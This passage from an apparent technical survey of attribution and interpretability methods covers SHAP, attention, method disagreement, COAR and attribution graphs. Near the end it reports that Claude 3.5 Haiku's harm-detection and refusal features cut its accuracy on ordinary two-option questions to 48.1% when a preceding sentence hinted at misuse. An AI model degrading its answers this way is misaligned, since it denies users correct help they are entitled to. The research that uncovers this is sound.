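Gradients are useless for decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere, but trees make Shapley values cheap. Each leaf applies only when certain components are present and others are absent. If it requires *p* present components and *q* absent ones, it becomes active during a random order of arrival only if all *p* arrive before any of the *q*. The last of the *p* to arrive activates it, and the first of the *q* deactivates it. Counting the orders gives each component's share of the leaf's score:

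- each component that must be present: (p − 1)!·q! / (p + q)!
- each component that must be absent: −p!·(q − 1)! / (p + q)!

A tree with six leaves reproduces the scores for "acting not good". One leaf has a score of zero, and the other five give these shares:

| Leaf | Score | not | good | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" present, "good" absent | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| "good" present, "not" and "acting" absent | 4 | −2/3 | +4/3 | −2/3 |
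| "good" and "acting" present, "not" absent | 5 | −5/3 | +5/6 | +5/6 |
| "good" and "not" present, "acting" absent | −3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1 |
| All present | −2 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of masks. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is proportional to *T*·*L*·*D*² for *T* trees with *L* leaves and depth *D*. That is about 2.3 million basic steps for 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, whereas fifty columns have about 10¹⁵ masks. ProxySHAP applies a similar calculation to trees that imitate another model. TreeSHAP has no imitation error because it uses the model's own trees.

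TreeSHAP has two versions with different removal rules, so the name alone does not identify the calculation. The interventional version repeats the calculation for a set of reference records and averages the results. The path-dependent version needs no reference records. When a tree splits on an absent column, this version follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. This only approximates the conditional rule. In the example where tax always equals income, if a tree splits only on income, the path-dependent version assigns zero to tax, while the true conditional rule assigns it half of the prediction.

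### Attention weights

Attention weights show how strongly each position draws on every other. They require no extra computation and are easy to display as a heatmap, but a large weight does not necessarily mean a large effect. A weight of 0.9 on a vector that contributes 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector that contributes −5 adds −0.5. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show evidence against an answer. After the first layer, they are hard to attribute to single words, because each position already contains information from other words.

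Critics have shown that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights do not identify a unique reason for it. Serrano and Smith found that attention can highlight words that are required by the syntax but have no influence on the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be informative without being unique, and proposed testing whether a particular attention pattern is plausible. Attention rollout is meant to improve on the weights of a single layer. It averages each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, then multiplies the results across all layers. It still ignores the size and direction of the vectors being weighted.

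The experiments mostly support the critics. On text classification, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports strong results for methods based on Shapley values, followed by gradients, with attention alone notably weaker. The gap varies with the model and language. In the *ICE* tests, gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% for the LFM2 model in French, but for a Qwen model in German, attention scored 82.7% and gradients 80.4%. Attention is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by deleting the highlighted words.

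### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods all fit a linear formula to the model around one input. They differ in the inputs used for the fit and in whether the formula has to match the model's outputs or its gradients:

| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
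| Gradient | The input with almost no noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | The input with random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one component | Outputs |
| LIME | Masks weighted by the exponential kernel | Outputs |
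| KernelSHAP | Masks weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the input's numerical values instead of removing components. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is best everywhere. However well a formula fits the model on one set of inputs, its worst error on some other set is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any such formula could achieve over all inputs. For example, the formula 5 − 7·not − good + acting is exact for "acting not good" and for every text made by removing one of its words, but it predicts 6 for "acting" alone, where the true score is 0. If the model is linear, the smallest possible error is zero, so one explanation can be right everywhere.

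The theorem shows only that a bad set of inputs exists, and those inputs may not matter to anyone. To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues add the criterion that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value. Masks can also miss behaviour entirely. If a model computes sin(*wx*) and *wx* is a multiple of π, the output is zero with or without the column. Han and colleagues recommend noise-based methods for continuous data and masks for yes-or-no data, and find none of the eight methods suitable for general discrete data.

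Their criterion is too narrow as a general guide. In the credit example, it favours 0.01 and −5 over 30 and −10, but an applicant who asks what made up her score wants the second pair. Their own experiments support the more modest conclusion that the best method depends largely on the test. The researchers trained one linear model and three neural networks on each of two datasets, life expectancy and home-equity loans, and explained 100 predictions for each model. When the test replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When it added noise to the features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

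There are also theoretical limits to what any local explanation can tell a user about a complicated model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how many possible models an explanation rules out beyond those the prediction already excludes. If the model could be almost any function, common explanations add nothing to the prediction. They become informative only if we can assume that the model is simple or that its output changes slowly as the input changes. For example, knowing the slope at one point does not constrain the output a short distance away unless something limits how fast the slope can change.

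### How often explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

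The researchers turned these answers into six measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features on defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features on loan applicants. They also used a news text classifier and an image network.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. On the news texts, most pairs had the same word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

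On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other when they scored regions taken from human outlines of objects. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The choice of components may explain much of the difference, since an image has few outlined objects but tens of thousands of pixels.

High overlap on COMPAS means little, because two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average. For a news text of 44 words, about the average length in the study, two random rankings share an average of 25% of their top 11, so the 61% agreement the study reports between the gradient and gradient × input on text is well above chance. The study's main text does not contain the overall median correlation that Sarpong and Commey attribute to it, and a single median would hide how much the pairs of methods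 differ.

Much of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things. In the credit example, two methods rank the features of a simple two-column model in opposite orders because one reports rates and the other reports contributions. *GRANITE* (2026) focuses on two further causes: differences in how methods treat interactions and how they treat correlated features. It divides the data into regions where interactions and correlations matter less, so that the methods agree within each region. For "acting not good", separating texts that contain "not" from those that don't would remove the disagreement about the sign of "good".

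Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In disagreements that involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% without a principled approach therefore refers to 12 of 14 people, who may not be typical of the profession.

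### Newer comparisons

Later studies find the same partial agreement. On credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the whole dataset. The two methods' rankings of those eight were only weakly related (a Kendall correlation of 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features), and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. On emotion detection in text, *PLEX* (2025) compares LIME with a new method that needs no masking. The two chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three.

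*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between explanation methods depends on the prediction. The researchers used a transformer to sort medical abstracts into five categories, with 1,000 abstracts in each, by predicting whether a text implied a description of the category. They then compared the top 20 tokens from SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input × gradient and attention × gradient. Agreement was high for well-defined categories and much lower for the vague category of general pathological conditions, where the model was also least accurate. Disagreement may therefore help flag uncertain predictions, although the model's own class probabilities might do so with less work.

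Agreement among explanation methods is limited evidence that an explanation is sound, because some methods estimate the same quantity. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on tabular data as a practical sign of a robust explanation, and finds that they sometimes disagree even on the direction of a feature's effect. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so under the same removal rule they must agree apart from sampling error. Their agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the removal rule was sensible.

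*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of both the quality of the methods and the computation they need. Its score compares the model's accuracy when it sees only the highest-ranked features with its accuracy when it sees only the lowest-ranked ones, over many cut-offs. Higher scores are better, and a score near 1 means that the ranking separates the two groups of features almost perfectly. The comparison used loan and digit models with a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, and a small recurrent network for film reviews.

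| Method | Loan table | Digit images | Film reviews | Seconds (loan table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.55 | not run | not run | 1,717 |
| LIME × input | 0.57 | 0.39 | not run | 106 |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| LRP | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that model-agnostic methods get worse as inputs grow. Their data cannot show this for SHAP, because they ran it only on the tabular loan data, where it tied with Integrated Gradients. LIME did fall behind on the digits, but there it had to score 784 separate pixels instead of a few dozen patches. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks* also reports good results for SHAP-type methods on text transformers, which counts against the conclusion. The clearest result from the loan data is that all five methods produced rankings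 of almost the same quality at very different speeds.

The choice of replacement for removed pixels can also reverse the ranking of methods. On photographs classified by MobileNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.21 and Integrated Gradients 0.06 when the test replaced removed pixels with zeros. When it blurred them, Grad-CAM scored 0.20 and Integrated Gradients 0.80. Zeroing the scattered pixels that Integrated Gradients selects creates sharp specks that disrupt the network's prediction, while zeroing Grad-CAM's compact areas creates few edges. In one photograph of a parachutist, Grad-CAM's top 1% of pixels were all blue sky. The network was still 96% confident when given only those pixels, so Grad-CAM had found a shortcut that a comparison with a human outline of the parachute would have counted as an error.

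Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. An existing test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, so a method that gives every word 0.8 keeps 80% of the text and scores well because so much remains. They corrected this fault by rescaling each method's attributions until all methods kept the same expected number of words. After this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that were enough on their own to preserve the output. Their own method, which combines gradients and attention, did well at finding words whose removal changed the output.

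The methods for language models also differ in how much computation they need. Attention needs little because it reuses weights that the model has already computed. Huang and Chan point out that Value Zeroing, which blanks out tokens' internal vectors and measures the effect, needs many forward passes. ReAGent needs extra computation to run a second language model that writes replacement words.

### Access, cost and comparability

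The main practical differences between the two families are these:

| | Model-agnostic | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs for chosen inputs | Gradients, weights, activations or tree structure |
| Cost | At least about one run per component, often thousands in total | One or a few runs for most gradient methods, 20 to 300 for Integrated Gradients, none for TreeSHAP |
| Units | Anything the analyst can remove | Pixels, tokens, columns or cells of an internal grid |
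| Reference | The removal rule | An explicit reference, or an implied zero; none for the plain gradient |
| Randomness | From the choice of masks, unless the analyst uses all of them | None, except in methods that sample noise or references |
| Comparing models | Any two models that accept the same components | Only models that the method supports |

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the same broad picture of computing requirements. However, the number of runs is only a rough guide to the time and memory a method needs. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass and needs more memory, which can rule out gradients for a large model on modest hardware. Masked inputs are also easy to process in parallel, so 1,000 queries may not take 1,000 times as long as one.

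Integrated Gradients assigns attributions to individual tokens or pixels, but an analyst can sum them over a sentence or an object. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, so the sum is the sentence's or object's share of that difference. For a sentence, this share reflects the whole input changing gradually from the baseline, so it can differ from the effect of deleting the sentence alone. Summing plain gradients doesn't give such a share, because they don't divide the output difference among the inputs.

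Comparing models takes more care. The gradient and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input get the same explanation. LRP's variants and Grad-CAM also depend on how the network arranges its layers. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which heatmaps reproduced poorly across network designs. An analyst cannot tell from two different heatmaps alone whether the networks use different evidence or the method suits one design better.

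Using the same model-agnostic method for both models removes that doubt, but some differences remain. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout and finds that models of different types can make the same predictions and still get different attributions. The two models that used income and tax interchangeably show how this can happen under the interventional rule.

### Which method to use

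- **Only outputs are available.** Use a model-agnostic method with components large enough for the budget of queries. For a handful of components, compute the Shapley values exactly.
- **The model is a set of decision trees.** Use TreeSHAP with the interventional rule and a stated set of reference records. For boosted trees that classify, explain the log-odds, because the trees' outputs add up on that scale and not in probabilities.
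- **The model is a neural network and the question is what made up the output.** Use Integrated Gradients with a reference that means something to the reader. Check that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and repeat the calculation with a second reference.
- **The question is how the output responds to very small changes.** Use the gradient or SmoothGrad. For a change of realistic size, make the change and run the model.
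- **The input is a long text for a language model.** Score the tokens with input × gradient, sum the scores within each sentence, and then delete the leading sentences singly and together. The deletions can reveal an interaction that the first scores missed. Include a few low-scoring sentences too, since saturation can hide important ones.
- **The question is where in a picture the evidence lies.** Grad-CAM gives a quick, coarse answer for a convolutional network. Use masks or Integrated Gradients if small details or evidence against the class could matter.
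- **The task is to compare models of different types.** Use one model-agnostic method with the same components, the same removal rule and the same output scale, even if a faster method exists for one of the models.

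## Components found inside the model

The attributions for "acting not good" show how much each word mattered, but not how the model combined them. It might count "good" as praise and then make a large deduction for the negation, or it might treat "not good" as plain criticism from the start. Two small (invented) networks illustrate the difference. Each adds up the contributions of four internal units, which for the full phrase are:

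| Internal unit | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: "not" is present | −1 | −1 |
| Praise: "good" is present (second network: without "not") | +4 | 0 |
| Negated praise: "not" and "good" are both present | −6 | −2 |
| Praise of acting: "good" and "acting" are both present | +1 | +1 |
| Score | −2 | −2 |

Both networks reproduce all eight scores in the original table, so removing words from the input cannot distinguish them. LIME, Shapley values and the interaction indices therefore give the same explanations for both. Switching off the "negated praise" unit does distinguish them, because the score rises to 4 in the first network and only to 0 in the second. The sums are also exact, since a separate unit now represents the interaction between "not" and "good".

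Internal components are part of the model rather than of any one input, so the same component can appear in the explanations of thousands of predictions. But a model doesn't come with a list of its internal components and their meanings.

### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, the activations. A concept such as "stove" may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, but rarely to a single number. To find the direction, an analyst collects pictures with and without stoves, records their activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights, *q*, give the direction. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a new picture, the analyst multiplies *q* by the picture's activations *a*, number by number, and adds up the products.

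Finding a concept in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. For example, a kitchen classifier's activations might reveal whether a photograph was taken at night, even if that never affects the output. TCAV, an early remedy published by Been Kim and colleagues in 2018, measures how fast the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. Like any gradient, this rate does not show how much of the prediction the concept accounts for.

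Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced the same year, does give shares. It works at the last layer of an image network, where the score for a class is the product of the activations and a list of class weights *w* (plus a constant). The method approximates those weights by a sum of concept directions, with a remainder *r*:

w = s₁·q₁ + s₂·q₂ + … + r

The score for one picture then splits in the same way:

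w·a = s₁·(q₁·a) + s₂·(q₂·a) + … + r·a

Suppose the weights for "kitchen" are 0.8 times the stove direction plus 0.5 times the cupboard direction, plus a remainder that the available concepts cannot express. If a picture's values are 5 for stove and 2 for cupboard, and the remainder contributes 1.5, the score is 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5. The remainder makes up almost a quarter of the score.

The split depends on which concepts are on the list. Stoves and cupboards often appear together, so their directions may be nearly parallel, and the fit can move weight from one to the other with hardly any change in *w*. Adding "sink" might reduce the weight on both. Somebody must label examples of every concept beforehand, so the method cannot reveal that a network relies on a watermark unless "watermark" is already on the list.

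CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, finds concepts without labels. It cuts pictures of one class into crops and approximates each crop's activations by adding non-negative amounts of a few recurring patterns. A person names each pattern by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. To measure importance, the method varies the amounts at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the output is due to each pattern. For a single picture, it draws a heatmap of where each pattern occurs. If a pattern seems to mix several things, the analyst can split it by repeating the procedure at an earlier layer. But the importance score is never negative, so it does not show whether a pattern counted for or against the class.

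Some recent methods for language models express the concepts found inside the model as words. The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic's interpretability team in 2026, measures how small changes in an intermediate layer's activations affect the model's later activations, then averages these effects over many positions in many texts to get one fixed translation from that layer's activations to tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. The lens lists concepts present at a layer but does not measure how much each one contributes to the output.

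### Ablating thousands of filters at once

Another approach uses the network's own parts as the components. In an image network, these can be the thousands of convolution filters, each of which responds to one small pattern anywhere in the picture. In a transformer, they can be attention heads and rows of weights. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use a method called COAR (component attribution via regression) to assign each part a share of a single prediction.

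COAR follows the recipe for input components, but it masks the model instead of the input:

1. Choose a random set of parts, always the same fraction of the total, and set their weights to zero. Researchers call this ablation.
2. Run the damaged model on the unchanged input and record the output.
3. Repeat many times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of parts left intact. The coefficients are the attributions.

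The output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is positive when the model is right. The researchers tested the method on three networks:

| Network and dataset | Parts | Number of parts | Ablated each time | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | Convolution filters | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (photographs) | Convolution filters | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
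| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, ImageNet | Rows of weight matrices | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

For each test picture, they then ablated new random sets of filters and compared the actual outputs with the formula's predictions. The correlation averaged 0.74 for the first network. It fell only to 0.70 and 0.68 when they ablated 12.5% and 15% of the filters, although the formula had never been fitted to sets that large. For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best of four other methods.

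That best alternative ablates each filter alone and adds up the effects. Another estimates the same effects from gradients. The remaining two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt Integrated Gradients to internal units, and their predictions correlated weakly with the actual outputs on all three networks. The test suits COAR, which learned from the same kind of random ablations that it had to predict. Still, the gap of 0.65 to 0.34 shows that adding up the effects of single ablations predicts the output poorly when a test disables about 1,136 filters at once, as each test on ResNet-50 did.

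Shah and colleagues describe the attributions as accurate, which is fair for a linear formula covering so many interacting parts. But a correlation of 0.65 means the formula accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the output, and 0.74 means about 55%. The rest comes from interactions and errors in estimating the coefficients.

They also warn that ablating a filter doesn't fully remove its influence. A zeroed filter still passes a value to the next layer, which may never have received that value in training. Suppose a filter outputs about 3 for every picture, and the following layers have adjusted to that constant. Setting it to zero could badly distort the prediction, and the filter would then receive a large attribution even though it carries no information about the picture. This is the removal-rule problem again, and the remedies are similar. An analyst can replace the filter's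 output with its average instead of zero, or run the calculation with two kinds of ablation. COAR works with other kinds, but its attributions always describe the model's response to the kind used.

Some of the most convincing evidence comes from using the attributions to change predictions. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard". Ablating three filters chosen from the attributions corrected the label and left the average margin on other pictures unchanged. In another experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on data in which half of the airplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test pictures cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%. Each filter is the same component in every picture, so the researchers could compare its attributions on ten pictures with and without the square. Ablating 25 filters whose attributions differed consistently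 between the two versions raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on pictures without it by no more than one percentage point.

None of this shows what the 25 filters detect. The researchers knew about the blue square because they had planted it. In an ordinary investigation, an analyst could use the attributions only to pick out a few filters, and would then have to look at the pictures that activate them to work out what they detect.

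### Attention heads that work together

ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to masked outputs to find interactions, can also treat attention heads as components. Butler and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They separately studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor.

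The aim was to find heads the model could do without. On 111 further questions, models pruned using ProxySPEX were more accurate than models pruned using a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random choices of heads.

Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the late layers than in the early ones. The procedure may have created some of these interactions. When the researchers switched off heads, they scaled up the remaining ones in the same layer to compensate, so each head's effect depended on how many others in that layer were missing. But they did this equally at every depth, so it does not readily explain the increase in later layers.

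The study explains accuracy over a set of questions, not a single prediction. To explain one answer, an analyst could use the same masks but record that answer's log-probability instead of accuracy.

### Features learned from the activations

Filters, neurons and attention heads are easy to list, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If this is right, a list of important neurons will be hard to interpret even if every attribution is correct.

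A sparse autoencoder is a small network intended to recover separate concepts from a layer's activations. It rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero. The dictionary entries are called features. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas" or "word that rhymes with *habit*", by reading the texts that activate it most.

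A transcoder also learns a dictionary of features, but it uses them to predict the output of one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token position separately) from that layer's input. It can therefore stand in for a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer design, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. This shortens the explanation, because one feature can replace a chain of near copies in successive layers. For an 18-layer model, the dictionary had up to 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active at each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, it had up to 30 million, of which 235 were active.

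### Tracing one answer through the features

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to draw an attribution graph, which traces a single output token back to the words of the prompt. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the factors by which it normalises its activations.
2. Replace every MLP layer by the transcoder's features. Keep the recorded attention patterns and factors fixed.
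3. At each token and layer, add an error node containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one. With everything else fixed, these effects are linear. The effect of *s* on *t* is the activation of *s* times a weight, so a feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
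5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. The standard setting reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Label the remaining features and group those with the same role.
7. Change some of the features in the original model and check that the other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Step 4 applies gradient × input at every stage of the computation instead of once from end to end. An explanation in terms of the input gives each word one number, whereas the graph shows the intermediate results through which a word affected the prediction.

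*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A good attribution to the words in the prompt would presumably point to "capital" and "Dallas". Because "Texas" is not in the prompt, it could not show whether the model worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both routes.

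The researchers tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to name California's capital.

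In a second example, Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum, and another determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as they had expected from the graph.

### How far the replacement matches the original

The graph describes a substitute for the model, and how good the substitute is depends on the measure used. For the prompt under study, the match is exact, but this doesn't measure the quality of the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error nodes absorb everything the transcoders fail to capture. The match would therefore be exact even if the features reproduced none of the MLP outputs.

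Without the error nodes and the fixed attention patterns, the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model produced the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original model completed correctly with confidence below 80%, which excludes the easiest tokens.

Another measure is the share of the graph that runs through error nodes. In one example with cross-layer transcoders, features accounted for 80% of the inputs to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features, because a single error node interrupts a path. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%.

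A substitute model can produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the two models respond to changes. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

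The checks on individual examples are more lenient than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, often set them to negative values instead of zero, and used the range of layers where the effect was greatest. But they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. They estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published examples are the successes.

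Some failures occur because the method fixes the attention patterns, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph shows that the model copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it recognised which option was correct. The method also shows only active features by default, although an answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nobody could trace why, because nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes.

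Later work has begun to explain attention, which was a gap in earlier work. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. They found that features for detecting harm and features for refusal together reduced the attention paid to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

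### The method in 2026

The free software package *circuit-tracer* computes and displays these graphs for suitable open models and lets users change features. The website Neuronpedia hosts graphs for selected models. Researchers have also extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3, a Google model that takes images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final diagram. For models that generate images, *DifFRACT* (2026) traces one feature at one position and one generation step, which falls far short of explaining a whole image.

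Size is still a problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs do not fit well in memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses at most 8,192 features and prompts of at most 550 characters, about a short paragraph. ContextCite, by comparison, can trace an answer to sentences in long documents.

Reading the graphs is also laborious, since even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how to group the features automatically. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions, and it builds its graphs from the model's own neurons, so it doesn't require training a transcoder first.

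In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models to safety work with results within about 18 months. That work includes investigating particular incidents, often to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Demand for explanations of single outputs has therefore grown, even as these two leading groups put less effort into explaining whole models.

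### One set of techniques for three kinds of component

COAR resembles LIME so closely because the calculation does not depend on what the components are. Zhang and colleagues argue that this holds generally. Researchers attribute predictions to parts of the input, to training examples and to parts of the model, usually in separate communities with separate vocabularies, but they rely on the same few techniques:

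| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Parts of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient × input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear fit to many removals | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

In this report's notation, all of these start from a value function *v*(*S*), and only the meaning of *S* changes. For training examples, *v*(*S*) is the output of a model trained on the examples in *S*. ProxySPEX is good evidence for the argument, because Butler and colleagues applied it to words, attention heads and training examples. In the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, they found pairs of near-duplicates whose joint influence on a prediction was less than the sum of their separate influences.

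Methods that use the same technique also share its faults. Removing one component at a time fails for duplicate training examples and redundant attention heads, as it does for "1 OR 1", because the remaining one can still produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that solutions can be shared too, and that researchers can look for new methods where a technique has been used for one kind of attribution but not another. For example, second derivatives are common in attribution to inputs and training data but had not yet been used for model components.

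They also discuss the opposing view, that the three fields have different aims and have done well separately. The case for unity is strong for the calculation but weaker for the rest. Each value of *v*(*S*) takes one query when the components are words, but a new training run when they are training examples. The CIFAR-10 study was feasible only because other researchers had already trained 300,000 models. Sparse autoencoders also don't fit naturally in the table, because their main task is to find components rather than score them.

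### What internal components add and what they require

Internal components can reveal intermediate results such as Texas, and an analyst can follow one component across many predictions. This requires access to the model's internals. Using features also requires a dictionary, which is expensive to train for a large model.

The labels are a further source of error. In arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found they had made many mistakes when labelling features from examples of text. One feature they had taken for "the sum ends in 5" actually responded when a 6 and a 9 were added. No such complete check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request", and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell how well it fits.

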